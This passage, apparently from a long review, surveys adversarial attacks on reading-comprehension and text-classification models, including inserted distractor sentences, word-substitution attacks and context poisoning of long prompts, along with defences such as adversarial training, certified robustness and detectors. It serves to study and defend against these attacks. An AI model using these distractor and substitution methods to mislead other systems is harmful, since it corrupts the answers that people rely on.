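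By the definitions used so far, this is oversensitivity, because the predicted label changes while the article's subject stays the same. But the network also responds too little to the rest of the article, which looks more like overstability. Both faults can come from relying on too few cues. Oversensitivity shows up when an edit changes a cue but not the correct label, and overstability shows up when an edit changes the meaning but not the cues.

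Mudrakarta and colleagues found both overstability and oversensitivity in one network, which answers questions about images. Replacing the subject of a question with an unrelated noun left 75.6% of its correct answers unchanged. Putting the empty phrase "in not a lot of words" in front of the questions lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%. Liang and colleagues didn't run an equivalent word-replacement test on their classifiers, such as keeping "historic" and replacing the rest of the article, so the evidence for overstability in those classifiers is indirect.

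### Distraction inside current language models

Current language models are built from attention heads, small components that each compute how much one position in the text should draw on every other. Researchers can switch a head off, or block its access to some of the words, and measure how the answer changes.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied irrelevant text that shares no content with the question and suggests no rival answer. Putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin". They traced part of the effect to a small group of "intrusion heads", which shift some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant text and raise the scores of words related to that text. The score for "Berlin" falls mainly because these heads pass on less information from the question, and the irrelevant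 words do little to lower it directly.

Stopping about ten of these intrusion heads from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy that four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had lost to distractors, and largely preserved the benefit of helpful text. *Llama See, Llama Do* had described contextual entrainment, in which words become more likely outputs when they appear in the prompt. The intrusion heads seem to differ from the heads behind entrainment, since none of the twenty strongest belonged to the entrainment set.

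Other ways of blocking heads have had more mixed results. *EXCISE* (2026) describes masking heads that earlier studies had linked to distraction, then testing the models on medical multiple-choice questions. Masking raised accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8% when an added sentence pointed to a wrong option, but lowered it from 78.5% to 32.9% when the sentence pointed to the correct one. The masked models avoided whatever option the added sentence suggested and had not learned to judge whether the sentence was relevant.

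The irrelevant sentences in Kukreja and colleagues' main analysis resemble AddCommon's stray words more than AddSent's distractors. Their running example does include a sentence much like AddSent's, "The capital of France is Paris", which changes the name and gives a different answer, but adding it raised the score for "Berlin". The model could already name the German capital, so the sentence probably served as an example of how to answer. In SQuAD, a model has to take its answer from the passage, so a similar sentence adds a competing answer.

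Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, offer a model of distraction closer to that competition. The softmax function in their model turns the scores of the true evidence and the distractors into shares of the attention, so a single distractor that scores as high as the evidence leaves the evidence with at most half. The model of distraction is a simplification, since a real language model combines many attention heads over many layers. In their experiments, distractors in the same format as the true statement reduced accuracy the most.

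Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found that reasoning models pay disproportionate attention to distractors, especially when they answer incorrectly. This is only a correlation, and attending to the right words doesn't guarantee a right answer. In the memory tests in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), models often attended to the correct item but misread it. Removing the distractors' content helped more than sharpening attention.

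Competition from question-like text is therefore a plausible explanation for errors in both BiDAF and current models, though their designs are very different and nobody has shown that the same computation causes the errors in both. The effect of unrelated text appears to be at least partly separate. Kukreja and colleagues could test this by blocking their intrusion heads on AddSent and AddCommon passages. If the two effects are separate, blocking them should help more with AddCommon's stray words than with AddSent's distractors.

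## Training models to resist the attacks

An obvious defense against AddSent is to put distractors in the training data, so that a model learns not to answer from them. To test this, Jia and Liang ran AddSent's automatic steps on SQuAD's training set, without the crowdworkers' repairs, and trained a BiDAF model on the original and altered passages together. As a control, they trained another on the original passages alone.

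| F1 on | Trained on original passages | Trained on original and altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

On AddSent, the retrained network recovered most of the lost F1 and did barely worse on ordinary passages. Jia and Liang checked this result with AddSentMod, which generates distractors by the same rules but puts them at the beginning of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". Neither change should matter to a model that checks whether a sentence is about the right person or event, but the retrained network did only 5 points better than the control on AddSentMod.

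Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject AddSent's usual fake answers. But it can't have ignored every last sentence, because some of them contain SQuAD's correct answers and the model's score on unaltered passages barely fell. More likely, it ignored a last sentence only when that sentence had some other mark of AddSent, such as a familiar fake answer.

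Researchers working with images can generate new adversarial examples at every step of training, targeting the network's current weaknesses. Jia and Liang considered this infeasible with attacks as slow as theirs, so they trained BiDAF on one fixed set of distractors, whose peculiarities it could learn.

### Varying the distractors

Wang and Bansal designed AddSentDiverse to remove both regularities from the training data. It puts each distractor at a random place in the passage and uses the correct answer to another SQuAD question of the same type as the fake answer, so a fake location is no longer always "Chicago". Because a phrase that is fake in one passage is correct in another, the model can't learn to reject particular phrases.

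They tested the successor to BiDAF mentioned earlier, with altered passages making up 20% of the training data. The table gives its F1.

| Training data | Original passages | AddSent (distractor last) | Distractor first | Distractor at a random place | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

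AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and the fake answers, while the middle row changes only the position. Moving the distractor to the beginning lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. Of the two shortcuts, the model had therefore relied mainly on position.

A model trained with the distractor always first has the reverse problem. It scored 79.8 when the distractor came first but 60.2 when it came last. Under either fixed placement, one end of an altered passage never contains the correct answer. Random placement leaves correct answers spread through the passage much as they were before, so position doesn't help the model identify the distractor.

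The AddSentDiverse model still scored 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on ordinary passages. Wang and Bansal gave it two more inputs for each word in the passage and question, which show whether the other text contains a synonym or an antonym of that word, according to WordNet. This raised its F1 to 78.9 on AddSent and 84.5 on ordinary passages. Without distractors in the training data, the same inputs raised the AddSent score by about as much, from 42.5 to 44.6, but left the ordinary score unchanged. The inputs therefore help a little but can't replace training on distractors.

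Of this model's remaining errors on AddSent, 88 were on questions it also got wrong without a distractor, and 46 were answers taken from the distractor. This is a real improvement, but all the test distractors follow AddSent's sentence rules, so the model may have learned to recognise a near-copy of the question with a word or two replaced. Wang and Bansal didn't test it on AddAny or on distractors people wrote from scratch.

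### A near-perfect score and a possible leak

In January 2026, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh reported almost closing the gap between scores on SQuAD and AddSent. They trained two sizes of ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, on a mixture with about 20% AddSent data. Their scores are exact match, so they aren't comparable with the F1 scores above.

| Model and training | SQuAD | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
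| ELECTRA-small, SQuAD only | 78.16 | 53.99 |
| ELECTRA-small, mixture | 62.85 | 66.57 |
| ELECTRA-base, SQuAD only | 85.46 | 68.90 |
| ELECTRA-base, mixture | 89.97 | 88.43 |

ELECTRA-base's scores rose to 90.73 and 89.89 when an extra training objective taught it to prefer the correct name or date over others of the same type in the passage. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh attribute the difference between the two model sizes to capacity, since ELECTRA-base has about eight times as many parameters as the smaller model.

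A more worrying explanation for ELECTRA-base's results is that some test questions may also have been in its training data. AddSent's 3,560 rows cover only 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set, and most of those questions appear several times. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained on 1,779 AddSent examples, almost exactly half of the rows, but don't describe how they separated training rows from test rows.

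Suppose they split the rows at random. A test row whose question appears in three other rows would then have at least one of those in the training half with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 87.5\%$$

The model would already have seen the question, the original passage and the correct answer, and would only have to remember them. If they scored the model on all 3,560 rows, half of the test rows would themselves have been in the training data.

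ELECTRA-base's score on ordinary SQuAD is also suspicious because it rose by 4.5 points after training with distractors, while the scores of BiDAF and Wang and Bansal's model fell slightly. The paper reports that one training mixture included 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples but doesn't name their source, and SQuAD's development set has exactly that many questions. If the model trained on that set, neither of its scores is good evidence of how well it answers new questions. ELECTRA-small's result is evidence against this, since training on the test questions should not have lowered its SQuAD score by 15 points.

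The paper therefore doesn't rule out a leak, and the score of 88.43 is weak evidence that the model can resist new distractors. A sound split would keep all versions of a question, and preferably all questions about the same article, together in either the training set or the test set. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh suggest AddOneSent as a future test, but it contains the same questions and draws on the same distractors. Testing on AddSentMod, using questions outside the training data, would be more informative.

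### When resistance to one attack weakens another

A model that resists distractors has to notice small differences between the question and a sentence. To resist synonym edits, it has to disregard some of those differences. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, trained models for each task separately. Their "semantic different" examples combined AddSent passages with unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, though they tested only on answerable ones. In their "semantic equivalent" examples, a program had replaced words with synonyms. These are the F1 scores of BERT-base:

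| Training data | Semantic different | Semantic equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 48.8 | 73.1 |
| Semantic different only | 77.8 | 26.4 |
| Semantic equivalent only | 48.8 | 79.9 |
| Original and both kinds | 84.1 | 76.5 |

Training on synonym edits didn't help at all against distractors, and training on distractors made the model much worse at handling synonyms, with its score falling to 26.4. That drop probably exaggerates the conflict, because a model trained on many unanswerable questions may decline to answer too often. The scores of two older networks dropped less, from 65.1 to 51.7 and from 67.0 to 52.0.

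Training on both kinds of example improved BERT-base on both tests but lowered its F1 on original passages from 82.7 to 79.0. The two older networks still handled synonyms slightly worse than they did after ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues also used dictionaries to compare the question with the sentence containing each candidate answer, lowering the answer's probability for a mismatched name and raising it for a synonym. With this adjustment, the BERT-base model trained only on "semantic different" examples scored 66.1 on synonym edits instead of 26.4.

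### Guarantees against word substitution

Adding altered texts to the training data can cover only a few of the possible edits. With the substitutes allowed in one experiment, the median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ versions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained neural classifiers whose answers they could prove correct for every version of a text at once.

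Let $S(x,i)$ be the list of words allowed at position $i$ of text $x$, including the original word. Classifier $f$ is certified on $x$ if a calculation proves that

$$f(\tilde{x}) = y \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \text{ with } \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ at all positions } i$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The lists contain up to eight of each word's nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler also uses. A language model removes substitutes that would make the text much less probable.

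A seemingly simpler defence, giving every word and its neighbours the same vector, would stop substitutions from affecting the network but would also make words with opposite meanings indistinguishable. Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours would merge 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group, which includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They instead calculated the range of outputs that the substitutes allow. Consider an invented classifier that adds up a score for each word and labels a review positive if the total is above 0:

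| Word | Score | Substitutes | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 1.5 | amusing (1.1), comical (0.8) | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| film | 0.2 | movie (0.0), picture (−0.1) | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| slow | −0.3 | sluggish (−0.6), unhurried (−0.2) | −0.6 to −0.2 |

There are 27 combinations, but the lowest total is just the sum of the three lowest scores, 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.1. This is above 0, so the model labels every combination positive. If "sluggish" scored −0.8 instead, the lowest total would be −0.1 and the review would have no certificate.

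For a neural network, Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which repeats this calculation layer by layer. It starts with the lowest and highest value of each number in the substitutes' word vectors. If a layer computes a weighted sum with weights $a_j$ and constant $b$, and its inputs lie between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, the output lies between

$$\ell = b + \sum_j \min(a_j \ell_j,\; a_j u_j) \quad\text{and}\quad u = b + \sum_j \max(a_j \ell_j,\; a_j u_j)$$

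These limits always contain the true values but can be much too wide. Suppose one layer makes two copies of a number between 0.8 and 1.5, and the next subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the calculation treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.7 to 0.7. A certificate is still a proof, but an input can lack one even when no attack on it would succeed.

Jia and colleagues trained their networks to reduce both the ordinary loss and the upper limit on the loss, which also narrows the ranges. The table shows the accuracy of a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The attack is a genetic search through the allowed substitutes.

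| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly substituted copies of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews on which a network withstands every combination must lie between the figures in the two columns. For the network trained with bounds, those figures differ by less than a percentage point. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours. The main drawback was a fall in ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%.

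The guarantee covers only substitutions from the chosen lists. TextFooler and PWWS can use words outside them, so either could still change the label of a certified review. If a list contains a bad synonym, the certificate requires the network to give the same label even when the substitution changes the review's meaning.

### Certificates for larger models

Interval bounds widen with each layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they become too loose to certify BERT at all, and that its own method reaches 76.45% certified accuracy on IMDB. *SAFER* (2020) avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. It averages the outputs over many random synonym swaps, and an attacker's substitutions can shift that average by at most $q$. If the correct label leads every other label by more than $2q$, no allowed substitution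 can change the result. However, the averaging can reduce ordinary accuracy, which fell from 96% to 82% for SAFER in the 2022 paper's comparison.

Another kind of certificate limits how many words the attacker may replace, but not what the replacements are. The classifier keeps a random selection of $s$ of the text's $n$ words, hides the rest, and takes a vote over many such selections. If the attacker has replaced $d$ words, the chance that a selection hides all of them is

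$$\binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

and in those cases the attack has no effect. For a 20-word text with four words kept, this chance is 80% for one replaced word, 63% for two and 49% for three. With two possible labels, one replacement can therefore shift the vote by at most 20 percentage points, so a label with more than 70% of the vote is safe. Against two replacements it needs about 87%, and against three even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

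*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapted this idea to large language models. It first has a language model cut the text down to its most important words, then fills the hidden positions with synonyms and discards versions whose meaning seems too different from the rest. These steps should make the vote more decisive, but they also complicate the guarantee. It applies to the shortened text, and a word substituted by the attacker might change which words the language model keeps. The synonyms also depend on the words they replace, so hiding the attacker's word no longer removes all of its influence.

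*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports the highest recent figure, a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network that sorts Yahoo questions by topic. The method trains the network to have small first and second derivatives, so that its output changes slowly and smoothly. Despite its name, the figure measures accuracy under one particular attack, not the share of texts with a certificate, and it covers only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. Ordinary accuracy was 63.3%, so the network would classify about 57% of all texts correctly under the attack.

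The rival methods' scores in the same comparison seem to count all texts. Bouri and colleagues report 76.0% for interval bounds on IMDB under a genetic attack, close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured over all reviews. Jia and colleagues' result would be about 93% if it counted only reviews that the network had classified correctly. If the other scores also use all texts, the best earlier method's 67.3% on Yahoo is about 10 points higher than the new method's score, rather than 23.4 points lower.

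### Why a guarantee doesn't cover an added sentence

A substitution certificate does not cover added sentences, because it compares two texts position by position and an added sentence has no original words to compare with. In the funny film example, an extra word could add any score to the total, and the ranges for the other three words would not limit that score. The certificate also ensures that a model treats similar words alike, while resisting AddSent requires the opposite, telling similar words such as ABC and NBC apart.

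*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) gives classifiers a robustness guarantee that also covers inserted and deleted words. The method randomly deletes words to make shortened versions of a text, then takes a vote over the classifier's predictions for them. If it deletes 90% of the words, a single inserted word disappears 90% of the time, but ten inserted words all disappear only 35% of the time. The method deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts because those texts remain recognisable after more deletions.

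This raised the average number of edits that the guarantee covers by more than 50%. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about ten million ways to insert one word into a 200-word text, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits. Adding the distractor about NBC's foreign distribution takes ten edits, one for each word.

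A guarantee against ten arbitrary insertions would not always be desirable, either. If someone added "I was joking, and the film is actually terrible" to a favourable review, a classifier with that guarantee would still have to label it positive. To avoid this, the guarantee would have to cover only insertions that leave the correct label unchanged, and we cannot identify those by counting words.

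### Detecting replaced words

A separate program can instead screen for altered texts before the classifier acts on them. The detector that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2026 uses a part of ELECTRA originally trained to spot words that another network had replaced. The detector masks the five most suspicious words and runs the classifier on the text with and without them. If the confidence in the original label changes by more than about 0.3, it flags the text.

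The detector caught 97.5% of TextFooler's alterations and 98.1% of PWWS's on AG's News, with its threshold set to flag 10% of unaltered texts. That false alarm rate is too high where attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 texts were altered, the detector would flag about 1,000 unaltered texts along with them. The attacks in the test also weren't designed to evade the detector. An inserted sentence such as the one about Cameron Crowe might escape it even without being designed to, because it contains no replaced words.

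## How later models score, and what benchmark accuracy leaves out

A model's score on ordinary SQuAD passages does not show how well it performs when a distractor is added. The BiDAF ensemble scored 4.5 F1 points higher than the single network on ordinary passages, but that lead disappeared under AddSent. Anyone who chose the ensemble for its higher score would have had to run several networks without any gain on the altered passages.

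An ordinary average can even rank the worse reader first. Suppose a shortcut, such as picking a phrase of the right type near words from the question, gives the correct answer to a share $s$ of the test questions. If a model's accuracy is $a$ on those questions and $b$ on the rest, its overall accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

Suppose $s = 0.9$. A model that can only follow the shortcut, but does so perfectly, has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so it scores 90%. A model that reads the whole question but gets 12% of each kind of question wrong scores 88%. If distractors make the shortcut fail on most questions, so that $s$ falls to 0.2, the first model drops to 20% and the second stays at 88%.

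Adding more test questions of the same kind would measure a model's average accuracy more precisely, but it would not show that the model relies on a shortcut. SQuAD's training and test questions came from the same sort of crowdworkers and articles, so a shortcut that works on 90% of one set will work on about 90% of the other.

### Passing the human score

In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft each announced that its system had matched or beaten people on SQuAD. Their exact match scores were 82.44 and 82.65, against 82.30 for people. On F1, both systems scored about 88.5 and people scored 91.2, so the announcements were true only for exact match.

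Exact match is also less fair to people than F1, since it penalises them for disagreeing about an answer's first or last word. A model trained on tens of thousands of highlighted answers can learn where workers usually start and stop highlighting, which raises its exact match score without improving its reading. The F1 gap was harder to dismiss, but it closed later that year, when an ensemble of BERT models reached an F1 of 93.2.

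These scores all came from ordinary passages without distractors. Distractors had hurt the 2017 models far more than people, so the tied scores did not measure a large difference between models and people.

### Tests that punish shortcuts

Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang released SQuAD 2.0 in June 2018. It adds more than 50,000 questions that can't be answered from the passage. Crowdworkers wrote them to look answerable, so a model has to recognise when to decline. A strong system that scored 86 F1 on version 1.1 scored 66 on version 2.0.

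Training on unanswerable questions does not seem to fully protect a model from distractors. Wu and colleagues trained DeBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on each version of SQuAD and added an AddSent-style sentence to the start of the test passages. The model's F1 fell by 11.5% on version 1.1 and by 27.9% on the answerable questions in version 2.0. Some of the drop on version 2.0 may come from the model declining to answer questions it should have answered. The quality of the added sentences is also doubtful, because people answered poorly on a sample of those that fooled GPT-3.5.

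To build contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, an expert makes small changes to a test item that also change the correct answer. A set might pair a question about who handles a network's domestic distribution with one about its foreign distribution, for a passage that answers both. The score, called consistency, is the share of sets in which the model gets every item right. A model that ignores "domestic" and "foreign" will give the same answer to both questions, so it won't get credit for the set.

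Low consistency doesn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut, however. A model that gets each item right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four items in a set right only $0.9^4$, or 66%, of the time. Independent errors also lower scores under AddSent's worst-case scoring.

Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, on these sets. Its consistency was well below its score on the original items alone. Consistency had improved a lot since 2020 on four of the datasets, but on two others, BoolQ and DROP, it had not risen as much as ordinary scores. Asking the model to write out its reasoning hardly helped. Gupta and colleagues also point out that an expert can write about 1,000 such items in a week, so the effort involved is a poor reason not to use them.

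Other researchers had people write new questions while a model tried to answer them, and kept the ones it got wrong. Max Bartolo and colleagues collected 36,000 reading comprehension questions this way in 2020, using BiDAF, BERT and BERT's successor RoBERTa. Such questions are useful for training, but scores on them are hard to interpret. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) points out that any model that makes errors will score zero on a test made only of those errors, and that similar models will do badly for the same reason. Even a careful person could score zero on a test made only of cases where they disagreed with the majority.

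The same caution applies to AddAny, which searches until the model fails. The BiDAF ensemble's score of 2.7 therefore shows how easily such a search succeeds, but it is weak evidence of how often the ensemble would err on text that was not found this way.

### AddSent scores since 2017

Bowman compared Jia and Liang's best model on ordinary SQuAD with two newer models that another team had tested. The fourth row below comes from Gupta and colleagues, who tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and reported the best result. The table also includes Jia and Liang's crowdworkers for comparison.

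| | Year | SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |
| Best model in Gupta and colleagues | 2023 | 93.8 | 85.0 | 84.1 |
| Crowdworkers | 2017 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

Between 2017 and 2019, the gap between AddSent scores and a perfect score halved, from 61 points to 31, although nobody had designed BERT or XLNet to resist distractors. Both models were pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, whereas in the 2017 systems only the word vectors were.

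The 2023 figure for AddSent may not be comparable with the others. In the first three rows, choosing the worst sentence lowers the score by 8 to 11 points more than adding a random one does. In the fourth row, the difference is only 0.9. Gupta and colleagues may have averaged the scores over all versions of each question instead of keeping the lowest. If so, 84.1 overstates the progress since 2019 and does not show that the model beat the crowdworkers' 79.5. It is also possible, but less likely, that the model's errors were unusually consistent, so that it failed on every version of a question or on none.

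AddOneSent is the safer comparison between models and crowdworkers because it has one distractor per question. The best model scored 1.2 points above the crowdworkers without the distractor and 4.2 points below them with it. This comparison still depends on the scoring, because the released files seem to contain the unaltered passages too, and counting those would inflate the model's score.

Other details of the set-up can change a score far more than a new model does. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) used TextFlint's version of AddSentDiverse, the variant of AddSent with varied positions and fake answers. They tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 9,292 questions, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt, alongside models trained on SQuAD.

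| Model | F1 without distractor | F1 with distractor |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.1 | 32.5 |
| DeBERTa | 93.7 | 46.4 |
| LUKE | 95.2 | 57.5 |
| text-davinci-003, no examples | 66.8 | 55.6 |
| text-davinci-003, one example | 88.2 | 70.8 |
| text-davinci-003, three examples | 89.6 | 68.0 |

BERT scored 72 on AddOneSent but 32.5 on TextFlint's version. The varied positions and answers are unlikely to be the main reason, since Wang and Bansal's model scored about the same with and without them until it had trained on distractors. The 2017 scores include questions with no distractor, but if there are 213 of these in 1,000, as estimated earlier, they account for only about 4 points. The more important difference is probably that TextFlint has no crowdworkers to repair its generated sentences or reject those that contradict the passage. Some of the BERT answers marked wrong may therefore be reasonable.

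The comparison within the table is more reliable. Text-davinci-003, given three examples in its prompt, lost 21.6 points, while BERT lost 54.6, although their scores before the attack were within 3 points of each other. Text-davinci-003's smaller loss without examples means less, because its score before the attack was also much lower and varied by about 10 points with the wording of the prompt.

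AddSent scores for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find and may not exist. The nearest figures are for older models. In Wu and colleagues' tests on SQuAD 1.1, adding an AddSent-style sentence lowered the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo by 9.2%, Llama-3-8B by 10.8% and Mistral-7B by 5.3%. It lowered all three models' scores more than any of the other 15 artificial edits did. Random changes to letters lowered GPT-3.5's score by less than 1%. These scores count a response as correct if it contains a reference answer anywhere, so a model that mentioned both the correct answer and the fake one would still get full credit.

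### Citing old failures against new models

Bowman mainly objected to how researchers cite results like Jia and Liang's. He accepted that the 2017 paper had exposed a serious weakness and was a needed correction. But later papers often cited it as evidence about "current deep learning systems" without mentioning that the models it tested predated BERT. Readers would conclude that neural networks in general fail this way, even though the best systems had already halved the error. He called this "underclaiming", the reverse of hype.

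Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. Using older models can make a large difference to the results. On one commonsense reasoning test, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, which researchers could easily have used instead, scored 96%.

Bowman thought underclaiming was dangerous as well as inaccurate. Companies that can see a system working will stop listening to researchers who insist that it doesn't, even when those researchers warn about bias. People also can't prepare for the effects of more capable systems if they misjudge current ones. He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

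Gupta and colleagues started from the same complaint about BERT and checked which of the old problems had gone away. They collected the pairs of training and test data used in 177 papers, trained 19 models, and compared the models' ordinary scores with their scores on the harder tests. For 14 pairs, at least one model scored above 90% and lost no more than 3 points on data from a different source, so they advised researchers to stop using those pairs. Sentiment classifiers also did well on tests designed to make them fail.

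Reading comprehension was different. None of the models scored above 90 F1 on its own test set and held that level on data from elsewhere. The paraphrased questions are especially telling, because they separate a change of wording from a change that sets a trap:

| Test | Best F1 | Points below the same model's ordinary score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions paraphrased | 92.6 | 1.4 |
| Questions paraphrased with words found near a wrong answer | 85.9 | 8.1 |
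| AddOneSent | 85.0 | 8.8 |
| AddSent | 84.1 | 9.7 |

The second row nearly reverses AddSent by changing the question to bring it closer to a wrong answer already in the passage. The gap is nearly as large, so the models' remaining weakness extended beyond oddly worded sentences such as those about a "Champ Bowl".

Gupta and colleagues therefore support Bowman about the size of the problem but disagree with anyone who took him to mean it had disappeared. Their evidence has the limit he warned about, because they tested only models with up to 13 billion parameters, most of them trained for one task. Their results can't establish how the largest models of 2023 would have done, let alone those of 2026.

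They also found signs that the training data is partly to blame. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on WANLI, a more carefully built dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test, but its accuracy didn't drop sharply on HANS, a test that catches models relying on overlapping words. The best models trained on older data scored over 90% on their own tests but lost more than 20 points on two of the three parts of HANS. A large drop is easier to avoid when the starting score is lower, but this is still a real case of the pattern in the invented example, because the model with the lower average score depended less on the shortcut.

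### Distractors and newer language models

Later tests add whole paragraphs or documents to a language model's input, rather than the single sentence that AddSent added to BiDAF's. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), adding four misleading paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 score by 14 points on questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4 also helped generate part of the test, so a model can evidently help write distractors that it can't reliably reject.

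Lee and colleagues built NoisyBench in January 2026 from 11 existing datasets, covering retrieval, reasoning, tool use and alignment. Each of its 2,766 problems comes in four versions: alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, or with a "hard negative", a distractor that a language model wrote for that question. They reported that model performance fell by up to 80%.

That figure depends heavily on their use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. The table also gives the ordinary mean, calculated from their results for each dataset.

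| Model | Harmonic mean, alone → hard negative | Ordinary mean, alone → hard negative |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 → 48.0 | 80.2 → 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 → 47.6 | 75.8 → 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 → 50.2 | 75.4 → 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 → 6.3 | 48.5 → 26.8 |

The small model in the last row had the 80% fall in harmonic mean, mostly because its score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The losses are still heavy by the ordinary mean, at 45% for the small model and between 21% and 29% for the three larger ones.

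Hard negatives also changed the ranking. Gemini-2.5-Pro was clearly the best of the four models on clean problems, but gpt-oss-120b scored higher on both averages when hard negatives were added. As with BiDAF eight years earlier, a better score on clean problems didn't guarantee a better score with distractors.

MuSiQue, one of the 11 datasets, is the closest to SQuAD, since its questions require finding and combining facts from text. A random document barely affected Gemini-2.5-Pro there (87.3 to 85.0), but a hard negative cut its score to 37.4. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120b fell from 85.0 to 64.3. Jia and Liang removed sentences that contradicted the correct answer. Lee and colleagues instead filtered out distractors that might help a model, so some of the lost points could reflect real conflicts in the text. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

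Giving the models tools such as a search engine and a calculator raised their scores on clean problems but lowered them on noisy ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model working in several steps can use a distractor in an early step and carry the mistake into later ones.

How much misleading text does it take? Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled long prompts of up to 128,000 tokens (word pieces) with one passage containing the answer and many that did not. They varied the share of "hard" passages, which a keyword search had found for the question, and used harmless filler or random Wikipedia text for the rest. To see how early the damage occurs, they calculated

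$$\text{drop ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(0\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(10\%)}{\mathrm{Acc}(0\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(100\%)}$$

where the percentages are the share of hard passages among the distractors. If every hard passage did equal damage, the ratio would be 0.1. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of search questions it was 0.58, so the first tenth of the hard passages caused more than half of the total loss. The ratio varied between models and datasets, and with 200 questions per setting the individual values are rough, but most were well above 0.1.

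Gao and colleagues found that filtering passages out of a long prompt helped mainly because it made the prompt shorter. Removing misleading passages brought a substantial gain only when almost none were left, so removing half of them may achieve very little. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how passages compete for a model's attention.

Ghaffari and colleagues used records of invented facts and kept the length fixed at 300 records. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 found the right record every time among unrelated text. When the other records had the same format but concerned different people or things, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Only Claude Sonnet 4's drop was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 3 to 22 percentage points.

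Similar names caused fewer errors than a similar format. When the other records shared a surname with the correct one, Claude Sonnet 4 was back at 100% and GPT-4.1 at 98.3%. AddSent's distractors are similar in both ways. These results hint that the format may account for more of their effect, at least on newer models, but the samples are too small to say so with confidence. In a separate test, GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 out of 10 to 8 out of 10 as the surrounding text grew, a difference that chance could easily produce.

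### Small edits to the text itself

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested models from BERT to GPT-5 on six tasks, including sentiment analysis and mathematics. It used small edits of the kind that classifiers face, including misspellings, synonyms, negation and changes of style. GPT-4o wrote the edits and people checked them, with about 100 examples for each type of edit on each task. If an edit changed the correct answer, the model had to change its answer too.

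Their measure is the share of examples on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

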